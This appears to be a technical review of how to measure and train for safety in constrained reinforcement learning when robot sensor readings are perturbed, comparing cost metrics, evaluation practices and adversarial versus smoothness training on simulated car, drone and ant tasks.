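Two policies can have the same mean cost even if one has much worse episodes than the other. Suppose one policy has a cost of 5 in each of twenty episodes, while another has a cost of 0 in nineteen episodes and 100 in the twentieth. Both satisfy a limit of 5 on mean cost, but few people would consider the second as safe as the first. This objection to limits on mean cost is the starting point for *SteinGate* (2026), a training method aimed at rare bad episodes.

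Different measures suit different questions. In the table, C(ε) is the mean cost at perturbation budget ε, and ε_max is the largest budget tested.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | (C_1 + … + C_N) / N | What does an average episode cost? |
| Share of episodes over the limit | (number of episodes with C_i > κ) / N | How often does an episode exceed the limit? |
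| Violation rate | (C_1 + … + C_N) / (T_1 + … + T_N) | How much of the time is the robot breaking a rule? |
| Tail average, CVaR_α | Mean of the αN highest costs | How bad are the worst episodes? |
| Normalised cost | Mean cost / κ | How does the cost compare with the limit? |
| Area under the cost curve | (1 / ε_max) × ∫ C(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max | What is the average cost over a range of error sizes? |
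| Breaking point | Smallest ε with C(ε) > κ | How large an error does it take to make the policy unsafe? |

The share of episodes over the limit separates the two policies, at 0 and 5 per cent, but ignores how far over the limit an episode goes. A third policy with a cost of 6 in every episode would score 100 per cent and look twenty times worse than the one with the occasional cost of 100. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also lists the maximum violation, the largest cost of any single step, which is useful when cost measures severity, such as the force of a collision. In the Run and Circle tasks, where an ordinary violation costs 1, a single unsafe step usually brings the maximum to 1, so it shows almost nothing beyond whether any step was unsafe.

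### The worst tenth of episodes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, reflects both how often episodes go wrong and how badly. With α = 0.1 and twenty episodes, it is the mean of the two highest costs. The steady policy scores 5 and the erratic one scores (100 + 0) / 2 = 50. With α = 0.05 the erratic policy scores 100, so a CVaR means little unless the evaluator states α. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) proves that a sample's CVaR is never below its mean, so a policy whose CVaR is within the limit κ also has a mean cost within κ.

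The subscript in CVaR has two conventions. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write CVaR₀.₁ for the worst tenth of episodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the subscript for the quantile at which the tail begins, so the worst tenth is CVaR₀.₉. The textbook also calculates CVaR differently, as the mean of all costs at or above that quantile, which goes wrong when many episodes have the same cost. The erratic policy's 0.9 quantile is 0 because 95 per cent of its episodes have zero cost. Every episode is at or above 0, so the formula returns the overall mean of 5 instead of the mean of the worst tenth. Zero-cost episodes are common in this field, so evaluators should sort the costs and average the highest ones, as Tetteh and Fleming do.

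Tetteh and Fleming applied this measure to five standard constrained algorithms on three navigation tasks, with accurate observations, a cost limit of 25 and 100 episodes per policy. On one task, constrained policy optimisation had a mean cost of 19, within the limit, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. On another, a SAC-Lagrangian policy had a mean cost of 8, but its worst tenth averaged 76. Both policies had a danger that was not apparent from their mean costs, but they earned very little reward and so were barely performing the tasks. The algorithms that earned high returns exceeded the limit on average too.

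Whether CVaR is a reasonable pass criterion depends on the task. On one navigation task, Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter training and found that the return collapsed before CVaR came within the limit. On simulated running and walking tasks, several methods met the criterion with good returns. The estimate also uses only ten observations, the worst tenth of 100 episodes.

Dividing the tail average by the mean can give a misleading measure of hidden risk, because a mean near zero makes the ratio large even when the policy is safe. In Tetteh and Fleming's results, a safe policy for a hopping robot had a mean of 0.1 and a tail average of 1.0, giving a ratio of 10. A policy for a running robot had a ratio of only 1.9, but its tail average was 597.

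When a study reports only a mean and a standard deviation, readers can still roughly bound the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. For any distribution, this tail average is at most three standard deviations above the mean. (For the worst fraction α, the factor is √((1 − α) / α).) In Liu and colleagues' results under MR perturbations, the tail average on Car-Run is between 184.1 and 185.5, so the mean describes every episode well. On Drone-Circle, it is between 20 and 107. Even without perturbations, the Drone-Circle policies, whose mean cost was 4.55, could have had a tail average of up to 24, nearly five times the limit.

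### Normalised scores

Research on offline safe learning, in which a program learns from recorded episodes, mostly reports normalised scores. The formulas come from the DSRL benchmark, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built from 38 tasks:

normalised return = 100 × (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

normalised cost = C / κ

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task. The numerator and denominator of the cost fraction also include a tiny constant, so that κ can be zero. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1.

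Dividing cost by the limit κ gives every task the same safety threshold, even when one paper sets the limit at 5 and another at 25. It does not adjust for other differences between tasks, such as episode length. Under MR perturbations, the normalised cost was more than twice as high on Car-Run (37) as on Drone-Run (16), but a car episode lasts 200 steps and a drone episode 100. Assuming full-length episodes, the unnormalised costs per step were much closer, at 0.92 and 0.79.

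The normalised return also needs careful interpretation, because the recorded episodes include unsafe ones with high rewards. A score of 100 may therefore describe a tempting policy. With r_min = 0, the earlier policies A and B, which had returns of 100 and 150, would score 67 and 100, so a disturbance that turned A into B would appear to improve the policy.

The choice of r_min and r_max also differs between papers. DSRL uses fixed values for each task, because researchers can filter its datasets to make them harder. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) takes the values from the offline data. The two methods agree on a full dataset, but if a filter removed all episodes with returns above 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, a policy with a return of 80 would score 80 with the fixed values and 100 with values from the filtered data.

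Averaging over several cost limits can hide a violation. Liu and colleagues evaluate each algorithm in DSRL at three limits and average the results, which they liken to the area under a curve. *FAWAC* does the same with limits of 10, 20 and 40. Suppose an algorithm produces policies with costs of 18, 10 and 16 at those limits. The normalised costs are 1.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and their average of 0.9 counts as safe because it is below 1, although the first policy exceeded its limit by 80 per cent. Averaging over tasks can also hide violations. In the DSRL results, imitating only safe episodes gave an average normalised cost of 0.60 across the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but the cost was above 1 on two of the 15 tasks.

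These scores are still standard. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses them with one cost limit for each suite of tasks. It notes that the criterion constrains the average episode cost, not what happens in each state. The DSRL paper itself called for more sophisticated metrics that account for adversarial attacks.

### Cost across perturbation budgets

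Testing at one perturbation budget gives only one point on the cost curve. The area under the curve summarises the whole range of budgets, but very different curves can have the same area. Joining Fan and colleagues' measurements with straight lines from ε = 0 to 0.20 gives an average cost of 87 for Car-Run and 88 for Car-Circle, so the two policies are about equally fragile by this measure. Yet at ε = 0.05 the cost was 1.88 on Car-Run and 80.60 on Car-Circle, so only the Car-Run policy is safe for a robot with good sensors.

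The breaking point captures this difference. With a cost limit of 5, it lies between 0.05 and 0.10 for Car-Run and below 0.05 for Car-Circle. It also measures the safety margin, which was 0.02 for one car in the earlier speed example and 0.30 for the other, although both had a clean cost of zero. It doesn't measure how far the cost rises past the limit, so a policy whose cost rises to 6 can have the same breaking point as one whose cost rises to 256.

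Measured costs are lower bounds, so the true breaking point can be lower than the measured one. If the measured cost falls at a larger budget because the search did worse, an evaluator can use the higher cost from the smaller budget without further computation. On Drone-Circle, the cost of 54.8 at ε = 0.05 means that the worst-case cost at ε = 0.10 is at least 54.8, whatever the search at 0.10 found.

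### Return and cost in the same episode

Mean return and mean cost do not show whether the high returns and the high costs occurred in the same episodes. Suppose two policies each have a clean return of 100 and a cost limit of 5. Under perturbation, policy X has a return of 90 and a cost of 20 in every episode. Policy Y has a return of 110 and no cost in four episodes out of five, and a return of 10 and a cost of 100 in the fifth. Both have a mean return of 90 and a mean cost of 20. But X exceeds the limit in every episode while its return stays close to the clean value. Y exceeds the limit in a fifth of its episodes, and in those it also fails at the task, with a return of only 10.

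To separate them, an evaluator can count the episodes that are unsafe and still look normal:

share of hidden failures = (number of episodes with C_i > κ and R_i ≥ 0.9 × R(π)) / N

X scores 100 per cent and Y scores 0. The normal variation in clean returns is a sensible guide for choosing the factor, which is 0.9 here. Tetteh and Fleming look at the opposite combination by plotting return against cost for 200 episodes of each policy. They recommend reporting how often safe episodes occur and how much reward those episodes earn. On one navigation task, the robot was safe mainly in episodes where it achieved nothing, with returns near zero.

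By this measure, nearly every episode in Liu and colleagues' Car-Run test under MR was a hidden failure. Returns varied widely on Drone-Circle, so counting the unsafe flights that still had normal returns would require data from individual episodes.

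## What should an evaluation report and hold fixed?

Safety cost can differ between two tests because of the perturbation, but also because of different starting positions, a luckier training run, a better search or a change of units. To attribute the difference to the perturbation, an evaluator has to hold the other factors fixed, or at least report them.

### The same controller and the same episodes

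The policy's weights should stay frozen during the test. If the policy keeps learning from perturbed episodes, the result measures how well it adapts rather than how well the trained policy handles perturbations. Gu and colleagues distinguish "in-training" disturbances, which are present in both training and testing, from "post-training" ones, which appear only in testing. In their tests on a simulated running robot, noise hurt performance more in the post-training case, which resembles a sensor that fails after the robot is deployed.

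The rest of the controller should be frozen too. Many controllers rescale each input using a running average of past readings. If that average keeps updating during the test, it gradually absorbs a constant sensor error, so the effective perturbation is smaller than ε. Fan and colleagues also count any processing after the policy network as part of the controller, including the speed filter on their MetaDrive car.

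Clean and perturbed episodes should start from the same random seeds, which fix the starting position and other chance events. Suppose that clean and perturbed episode costs each have a standard deviation of 10, and a correlation of 0.8 when the seeds match. With 50 episodes of each kind, the standard error of the difference in mean cost is:

unmatched seeds: √((10² + 10²) / 50) = 2.0

matched seeds: √((10² + 10² − 2 × 0.8 × 10 × 10) / 50) = 0.9

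Without matching, the same precision would take five times as many episodes. The benefit of matching shrinks if the perturbation soon sends the robot somewhere quite different. It can disappear if the simulator and the perturbation draw from one stream of random numbers, because adding noise then changes every later chance event. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust learning methods, gives each perturbation its own seeded stream and runs 20 paired episodes per condition.

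A seed can't reproduce a run on a physical robot. Fan and colleagues ended every session on their small robot with an unperturbed run, and they treat comparisons within a session as their controlled evidence. This limits the effect of a draining battery or changing light, although mixing the order of the conditions would control for it better.

### What ε means in metres

Fan and colleagues apply the perturbation budget ε to the raw observation, before the controller rescales it. Their budgets range from 0.003 on MetaDrive to 0.20 on the Bullet tasks. The largest budget is about 67 times the smallest, but the error isn't necessarily 67 times as large, because the observations may use different units.

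On Car-Run, the car incurs a cost when its speed exceeds 1.5 or its distance from the centre line exceeds 2. The table is based on the assumptions that these thresholds are in metres per second and metres, and that the observation includes both quantities without rescaling.

| ε | Position error | Share of the 2 m threshold | Speed error | Share of the 1.5 m/s threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 cm | 2.5% | 0.05 m/s | 3.3% |
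| 0.10 | 10 cm | 5% | 0.10 m/s | 6.7% |
| 0.20 | 20 cm | 10% | 0.20 m/s | 13.3% |

If the observation gave speed in units of 10 m/s, an ε of 0.05 would instead be an error of 0.5 m/s, a third of the speed limit. Fan and colleagues report the thresholds but not the scale of each coordinate, so readers cannot tell whether the table applies to their own car. The same problem arises on MetaDrive, where the speed limit is 10 km/h. If a speed reading of 1 stood for 80 km/h, Fan and colleagues' largest budget of 0.007 would be an error of 0.56 km/h. If the reading were in km/h, the error would be 0.007 km/h, far too small to matter to a driver.

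Using a single ε for every coordinate also combines largely unrelated errors. An error of 0.05 is 5 cm in a position given in metres but almost 3 degrees in a heading given in radians. Some inputs have no physical unit. Fan and colleagues' robot receives 130 numbers, 128 of which are a neural network's compressed code for a camera image, and a change of 0.1 in that code can't be expressed as a distance or a difference in brightness.

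Chen and colleagues offer one remedy, which is to scale the noise to each coordinate's normal spread:

standard deviation of the noise in coordinate i = c × standard deviation of coordinate i in ordinary use

Setting the noise in each coordinate to a fraction c of that coordinate's normal variation makes tasks easier to compare. With c = 0.10, a position that normally varies by 5 m receives noise of 0.5 m, and a speed that varies by 0.4 m/s receives 0.04 m/s. However, a sensor's error doesn't depend on how far the robot usually travels, so an evaluator with a particular robot in mind would do better to take each coordinate's error from the sensor's specifications.

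Even a well-defined measure of a perturbation's size does not predict how much it will harm performance. Chen and colleagues tested a robot policy that works from camera images. The strongest blur changed the images by only 13 per cent but cut performance to a third of its normal level, while a brightness change about seven times as large had almost no effect.

### Which perturbations and how many sizes

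The evaluator must state how long each error lasts, as well as its size and range. If the test draws a new random error of up to 0.05 at every step, the car from the earlier speed example speeds on about 90 of the 300 steps in every episode. If it draws one error per episode and holds it, the car speeds on all 300 steps in 30 per cent of episodes and never speeds in the other 70 per cent. The mean cost is 90 in both tests, even though most episodes in the second are safe.

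Chen and colleagues define each perturbation by what it changes, how the test constructs it, how often the test redraws it, its size, its random seed and any schedule over time. A search needs a more detailed description because its strength depends on how long it runs. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 200 updates per reading for their MC and MR searches, whereas Fan and colleagues ran the released versions with 60. A longer search might have changed some of the comparisons in which the demonstration-based test came out ahead.

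Perturbation budgets should include zero, several values up to the one used in training, and at least one beyond it. Liu and colleagues compared trained policies at the same ε used in training. This shows whether training worked at that size, but not how much larger the perturbation can get before the policy fails. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a simulated running robot under a milder disturbance than it had trained with, at σ = 1.5 instead of 2.0. The robot stayed safe, but a deployed robot may meet disturbances that its designers did not allow for.

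Results under mild disturbances can also overstate how well a method works. Across Chen and colleagues' main tests, which measured task performance, robust methods beat standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level of disturbance and 5.1 at the strongest. They also found that methods did not reliably do best under the disturbances they were designed for.

Testing one family of perturbations is not enough. Xu and colleagues' temporally coupled tests showed far more danger than MC on Ball-Run and far less on Car-Run. Repeating the same search with different recordings can also change the result. Fan and colleagues' demonstration-based test first used recordings of each policy's own driving and produced costs of 4.9 and 0.0 for two Car-Run policies at ε = 0.10. With recordings from a different policy, those costs rose to 102.4 and 129.8. The policies and the perturbation budget had not changed,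 so the first costs were low because the search had failed.

A report should give the clean return and cost in the same table as the perturbed ones. Otherwise, readers could mistake a partial loss of return for an improvement, as they could with Fan and colleagues' Drone-Run results.

### How much 50 safe episodes prove

Suppose that each episode has a probability p of containing a violation. The chance of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives at least a 5 per cent chance of a spotless test is the 95 per cent upper bound:

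upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Episodes, all without a violation | Upper bound on the probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

After 50 episodes without a violation, the true violation rate could therefore still be as high as about one in 17 episodes. The quick approximation 3/n, where n is the number of episodes, gives 6 per cent. The same formula works for other events, such as a crash or an episode that exceeds the cost limit.

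A test in which the policy incurs no cost may not even establish that its mean cost is within the limit. Fan and colleagues' Drone-Run policy incurred no cost in 50 clean episodes of 300 steps. If a bad episode can cost as much as 300, a 5.8 per cent chance of one could bring the mean cost to 17.4, well above a limit of 5. Ruling out a mean cost above 5 without assuming anything about how a bad episode unfolds would take 179 zero-cost episodes.

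The bound also covers only the perturbations that the test used.

### Why one policy is not enough

Training starts from random weights and random experience, so the same method can produce a safe policy in one run and an unsafe one in the next. More episodes measure one policy more precisely but reveal nothing about the next policy the method would produce. With m policies and n episodes for each, the standard error of the mean cost is roughly:

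√(B² / m + W² / (m × n))

If the standard deviation is 10 both between policies and between episodes of the same policy, five policies with 50 episodes each give a standard error of 4.52. Running 500 episodes per policy reduces it only to 4.48. Using ten policies with 25 episodes each reduces it to 3.22 and keeps the original total of 250 episodes.

In Liu and colleagues' results, one bad policy probably accounts for the mean cost. They trained five Car-Run policies with a smoothness penalty based on MR perturbations, and report a mean cost of 25.7 under MC with a standard deviation of 51.5. If four policies had zero cost and the fifth had a cost of 128.6 in every episode, the mean would be 25.7 and the standard deviation 51.4. The numbers under MR fit the same pattern. The results would fit equally well if every policy failed in a fifth of its episodes, but then a designer could not solve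 the problem by discarding one policy. Reporting each policy's mean separately would distinguish the two cases.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends two ways to report results from a small number of training runs. The first is to compute confidence intervals by resampling the runs, which suits both reward and safety cost. The second is to report the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the results so that a few outliers do not dominate. For safety cost, this can discard the high-cost policies the evaluator is looking for. If four policies have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 128.6, trimming the highest and lowest values leaves a mean of 0.

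The formula for spotless episodes also applies to policies. If all five trained policies are safe, the method could still produce an unsafe one up to 45 per cent of the time. This limit falls to 26 per cent with ten safe policies and to 5 per cent with 59. An evaluator who will deploy one particular policy can instead test that policy thoroughly, but cannot then claim that the training method is safe.

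Training extra policies takes much more computing time than running extra tests. If an evaluator tests ten Car-Run policies from 50 starting seeds, once without perturbation and then under random noise, a constant sensor offset, MC and MR, each at four budgets, the total is 8,500 episodes. At 10 milliseconds per search, the upper figure that Liu and colleagues report, the MC and MR searches would take about 2.2 hours. Training the ten policies would take about 40 hours of computing, at the four hours per policy that they report. Training ten Ant-Circle policies, at their reported seven days each, would take 70 days.

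### Searching for rare failures

Random episodes are an inefficient way to find rare failures. Suppose a robot starts in an awkward corner once in 1,000 episodes and crashes in half of those cases. Its crash rate is 1 in 2,000, so a test of 50 episodes has a 2.5 per cent chance of including a crash.

In 2018 Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed searching for such cases in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. A good policy fails too rarely to provide enough data to guide the search, so they learned which situations were dangerous from related but less robust policies, including data from earlier in training. They then focused testing on those situations. On a simulated humanoid and a driving task, this found failures far faster than random testing.

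Choosing dangerous starts inflates the crash rate, but the evaluator can correct for this by weighting the crashes. If half of 100 test episodes start in the corner, about 25 will crash. Corner starts are 500 times as common in this test as in normal use, so each crash counts for 1/500. The estimated crash rate is 25 / 500 / 100, or 1 in 2,000, which is the true rate. The other half of the tests must still cover ordinary starts, because tests on the less robust policies may not have revealed every kind of failure.

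An evaluator cannot correct the result of an MC search in the same way without knowing how likely each sensor error is. The result shows that a harmful error exists within the ε-ball, but it doesn't show how often a real sensor would produce that error.

### Which policies belong in the ranking

A car that never moves has no safety cost under any sensor error, so it would rank first on safety alone. When Liu and colleagues highlighted the two safest methods for each task, they excluded any whose clean return was below 30 per cent of the ordinary PPO-Lagrangian policies' return. On Ant-Circle, this removed two methods with returns of 0.65 and 0.63, compared with 187 for the ordinary policies. Both had zero cost under every perturbation in the table and would otherwise have ranked as the safest.

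A rule like this is necessary, but the cut-off is arbitrary and can determine whether any method passes. On Drone-Circle, the safest method under MC had a mean cost of 0.88 and kept 44 per cent of the ordinary clean return. A 50 per cent cut-off would exclude it, and the safest remaining method had a cost of 6.77, above the limit of 5.

The rule also uses an average over training runs. One method on Ant-Run passed with a mean return of 383, but the standard deviation of 257 suggests that some of its policies did very little. Because the rule uses only clean return, it does not exclude a policy that does its task on clean inputs but stops doing it under perturbed ones.

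Liu and colleagues kept the excluded methods in the table and marked them with a star, while Fan and colleagues replaced one policy's result with a dash because its clean return was near zero. Keeping the numbers is better practice because readers can then apply a different cut-off. An evaluator can also add a row for a policy that does nothing, so that readers can see how low the cost is when the robot stands still.

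### What the available test beds can do

No widely used test bed covers all of this. Bullet-Safety-Gym supplies separate reward and cost, but Liu et al. and Fan et al. added their own perturbations. Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, is similar. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses eight of its speed-limit tasks and adds an adversarial disturbance. The Real-World RL suite (Dulac-Arnold et al., 2020) focuses on practical problems such as delays. *RoboPRO* (2026) tests robot arms among obstacles while changing their visual input and instructions.

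| Test bed | Perturbations | How it scores safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Testers add them | Unsafe steps, compared with a cost limit |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Testers add them | Episode cost |
| MetaDrive, as Fan and colleagues used it | Testers add them | Steps over the speed limit, with crashes counted separately |
| Robust Gymnasium | Observations, rewards, actions and environment | Cost on nine tasks, for example for speeding or falling |
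| Real-World RL suite | Signals, physical properties and delays, alone or combined | Optional safety constraints |
| RobustRLlib | Observations, actions, physical properties, rewards, costs, delays and appearance | Cost on robot tasks that vary only actions, physical properties and delays |
| RoboPRO | Camera images, clutter and instructions | Hazardous contact |

Robust Gymnasium comes closest to combining perturbed observations with a separate cost, but its published tests of constrained methods perturbed the actions and the cost signal, not the observations. RobustRLlib can perturb observations and score cost, but not in the same experiments.

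RobustRLlib reports a case of high task performance with unsafe behaviour. When a robot arm had to open a drawer under disturbances beyond the training range, two methods each succeeded in 99.6 per cent of episodes, but one kept within the cost limit for its joints in 84 per cent of episodes and the other in none. The second method had trained without a cost constraint, so it may have exceeded the limit even without a disturbance. Its cost in undisturbed episodes is needed to determine how much of the failure the disturbance caused.

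Adding a perturbation to an existing test bed is fairly easy, since a short program can alter each observation before the policy receives it, but changing what counts as unsafe is harder. *RoboPRO* criticises earlier benchmarks for recording only whether contact occurred or how many contacts there were, which treats nudging a cup by 2 mm the same as sweeping it off the table. Under such scoring, a perturbation could turn harmless nudges into breakages without changing the measured cost.

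## Does training against perturbations keep the cost down?

A designer can expose a policy to perturbed readings during training so that it learns to stay safe despite them. In simulation this works well against perturbations of the size and kind used in training, though it usually lowers the policy's return on unperturbed readings. Researchers disagree about whether the protection extends further. Liu and colleagues found that training on perturbed readings was safer than penalising a policy for reacting to them. Fan and colleagues tested defended policies that Liu's team had released, and found the reverse.

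### Adversarial training with a growing ε

Liu and colleagues call their method ADV-PPOL. It is PPO-Lagrangian with corrupted inputs, and each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, but an MC or MR search replaces every reading before the policy receives it.
2. PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy on the perturbed readings and adjusts the penalty weight λ using the cost that resulted.
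3. The program updates the reward and cost critics, which the search needs.
4. The perturbation budget ε grows by a fixed amount until it reaches its final value, 0.05 for cars and 0.025 for drones and Ants.

Training starts with a small perturbation budget because strong perturbations early on can keep the policy from exploring, and it then learns to be too cautious or learns nothing at all. Searching for perturbations also adds a lot of computation to training, since the search has to run at every step of data collection.

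In step 2, λ depends on the cost under perturbation. If a car is safe with accurate readings but has a cost of 40 with perturbed ones, λ rises and the car has to drive more cautiously. The limit of 5 therefore applies to perturbed driving during training, and the finished policies have a cost near zero when readings are accurate.

### Smoothness regularisation

The alternative, SA-PPOL, extends a method that Zhang and colleagues designed for ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy acts on accurate readings, and the program then searches for a perturbed reading ν(s) for each state it visited. The training loss gains one term:

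loss = PPO-Lagrangian loss + β × D_KL[π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ν(s))]

The weight β sets how strongly training penalises the policy for responding differently to the true and perturbed readings. If the mean throttle is 0.50 for the true reading and 0.56 for the perturbed one, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence is 0.06² / (2 × 0.1²) = 0.18. Training uses the response to the true reading as the target and changes only the response to the perturbed one. Plain SA-PPOL uses MAD to find ν(s), while SA-PPOL(MC) and SA-PPOL(MR) use the other two searches.

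Here λ depends on the clean cost, because the policy never drives on perturbed readings during training. The penalty makes the policy react less to errors, but it does not push the policy away from a safety threshold.

The MC and MR variants sometimes failed to learn the task at all. SA-PPOL(MR) earned a return of 0.3 on Drone-Run, where ordinary policies earned 346, and both variants earned less than 1 on Ant-Circle. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the penalty. Suppose a car is still learning and drives too slowly. At a true speed of 1.00, the MR search picks a reading of 0.95, because the policy presses the throttle harder at 0.95 and would earn more. The penalty then pulls the throttle at 0.95 down to its value at 1.00. When the true speed is 0.95, the search picks 0.90 and the penalty lowers the throttle there too, so each correction weakens a rewarding action. MAD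 looks for the largest difference in either direction, so its corrections don't have this bias. The MC search has a milder form of the problem, because actions that incur safety cost are often rewarding.

A delayed penalty might avoid this, though nobody seems to have tried it on these tasks. The pseudocode for SA-PPOL does not increase the penalty gradually, as ADV-PPOL does with ε. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which trains teams of agents to find routes, keeps a similar penalty at zero for the first part of training and then raises it steadily. It also trains on some perturbed readings, combining the two approaches.

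### What the first comparison found

The table gives the higher of the mean costs under MC and MR, followed by the change in clean return compared with ordinary PPO-Lagrangian. Liu and colleagues used the same ε in training and testing and set the cost limit to 5.

| Task | Ordinary | ADV-PPOL(MC) | ADV-PPOL(MR) | SA-PPOL | SA-PPOL(MC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184 | 0.02 / −10% | 0.04 / −11% | 13.8 / −5% | 3.3 / −2% |
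| Drone-Run | 79 | 13.5 / −24% | 6.6 / −35% | 52 / −2% | 23 / −36% |
| Ant-Run | 121 | 5.3 / −12% | 1.6 / −15% | 123 / −0.5% | 39 / −45% |
| Car-Circle | 89 | 9.0 / −40% | 2.2 / −39% | 126 / −2% | 91 / −2% |
| Drone-Circle | 24 | 11.2 / −56% | 6.8 / −49% | 73 / −15% | 55 / −32% |
| Ant-Circle | 81 | 9.0 / −35% | 5.7 / −34% | 82 / +6% | 0 / −99.7% |

Adversarial training cut the cost in every task, by more than 90 per cent in most. ADV-PPOL(MC), which was trained against MC, stayed within the limit in all six tasks under MC but exceeded it in five under MR. ADV-PPOL(MR), which was trained against MR, did better under the perturbation it was not trained on, exceeding the limit in two tasks under MC and in one under MR. So a policy that is safe under its training perturbation may be unsafe under another, even at the same ε.

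Clean return fell by about a tenth on Car-Run and by a third to a half on the Circle tasks. Plain SA-PPOL kept nearly all of its return in most tasks but exceeded the safety cost limit in all of them.

Training on random noise gave little protection against perturbations found by a targeted search. On Car-Run, noise-trained policies still had a cost of 184 under both MC and MR. On Car-Circle, they had a cost of 104 under MAD, compared with 5 for ordinary policies, so training on one perturbation can make another more harmful.

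### Distance from the threshold and reaction to errors

The Car-Run results suggest how the two approaches differ. In this task, return roughly tracks speed, and an MC perturbation makes the car drive faster.

| Training | Clean return | Return under MC | Rise | Cost under MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 561 | 625 | 64 | 184 |
| SA-PPOL | 534 | 567 | 32 | 13.8 |
| SA-PPOL(MC) | 552 | 568 | 16 | 3.3 |
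| ADV-PPOL(MC) | 506 | 553 | 47 | 0.0 |

The adversarially trained car reacts to the false reading about three-quarters as strongly as the ordinary car, but it stays safe because it starts from a lower speed. The SA-PPOL(MC) car reacts only a quarter as strongly, but it starts almost as close to the speed limit as the ordinary car and ends up slightly over it.

If this reading is right, neither policy would probably be safe at a much larger ε. If the rise in return doubles when ε doubles, the adversarially trained car would reach a return of about 600 and the SA-PPOL(MC) car about 584, both above the roughly 567 at which speeding had already begun.

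A car can also get a safety margin without robust training. The slower FOCOPS cars that Fan and colleagues tested had no cost up to ε = 0.10 and lost about as much return as ADV-PPOL. On Car-Run, at least, a designer should check whether lowering the speed limit used in training works as well as training against an adversary.

The reward lost through adversarial training also depends on the original policy's return. Liu and colleagues trained FOCOPS on MR perturbations in Car-Circle, which cut its cost under MR from 49 to 0.8 and left its clean return at 306, against 304 before. Ordinary FOCOPS had a much lower return than ordinary PPO-Lagrangian on this task, so it had less reward to lose. The adversarially trained versions of both algorithms ended with returns between 269 and 306.

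### Why a later test reversed the ranking

Fan and colleagues ran their demonstration-based test on six defended versions of the PPO-Lagrangian policies, with one policy per setting and 50 episodes each. These are the mean costs at ε = 0.10:

| Training | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| ADV-PPOL(MR) | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| ADV-PPOL(MC) | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
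| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| SA-PPOL | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| SA-PPOL(MC) | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| SA-PPOL(MR) | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded: clean return near zero |

All three smoothness methods had a lower cost than all three methods that train on perturbed readings, wherever there is a result. On Car-Circle, the best smoothness method had a cost of 0.8, while the best method trained on perturbed readings had a cost of 65.1. On Drone-Run, the policies trained on perturbed readings had a higher cost than the ordinary policy.

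One difference from the earlier comparison is the size of the perturbation. An ε of 0.10 is twice the training budget given for the car and four times the one given for drones, which could well explain the poor results of adversarial training. In the earlier speed example, the car can allow for an error of 0.05 by holding its reading at 1.45. But if the reading is 0.10 too low, the car drives at 1.55 and exceeds the limit of 1.5 at every step.

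But a larger ε cannot explain why SA-PPOL(MC) did so well. Its policies had a mean cost of 91 on Car-Circle under MC at ε = 0.05. A policy's worst-case cost cannot fall as ε grows, so the measured drop from 91 to 0.8 must come from the search for perturbations, the particular policy tested, or a difference in how the two teams set up the test.

Given the earlier numbers, an unusually safe policy is an unlikely explanation. Liu and colleagues' mean of 91 is over five policies, with a standard deviation of 16.8. If one of the five had a mean cost d below the overall mean, the standard deviation would be at least d / 2, so none can have been more than about 34 below it. Each policy therefore had a mean cost of at least 57 under MC. If the released policy is one of those five, the demonstration-based test missed most of the danger.

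On Drone-Run, SA-PPOL(MC) had a mean cost of 23 and a standard deviation of 16.7, so by the same calculation, one policy could have had no cost.

The way the demonstration-based test searches for perturbations is a likely cause of the low cost on Car-Circle. The test has no access to the policy's gradients, so it computes perturbations on a substitute network and relies on the real policy reacting the same way. When Fan and colleagues used the real policy's gradients against SA-PPOL(MC) on Car-Circle, the cost rose from 0.8 to 7.5, above the limit of 5. They report that their substitute networks fitted the defended policies about as well as the ordinary ones. But a network can match a policy's recorded actions without matching its reaction to small perturbations, which smoothness training changes.

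The ranking already depended on the perturbation in the first comparison. Under MAD, SA-PPOL(MC) had a cost of 0.04 on Car-Circle and 1.9 on Drone-Circle, while ADV-PPOL(MC) had costs of 4.4 and 7.6. Smoothness training did better against MAD, which resembles its own objective of keeping the action the same, and adversarial training did better against searches that target cost or reward.

The finding that adversarial training made Drone-Run more dangerous is also doubtful, because the ordinary policy's cost of 65.6 greatly underestimates its worst case. Using that policy's gradients, Fan and colleagues raised its cost to 267 at the same ε, although over only 20 episodes. That is higher than any cost reported for the policies trained on perturbed readings. Adversarial training evidently failed to protect the drone at four times the perturbation budget used in training, but the results do not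 show that it made the drone less safe.

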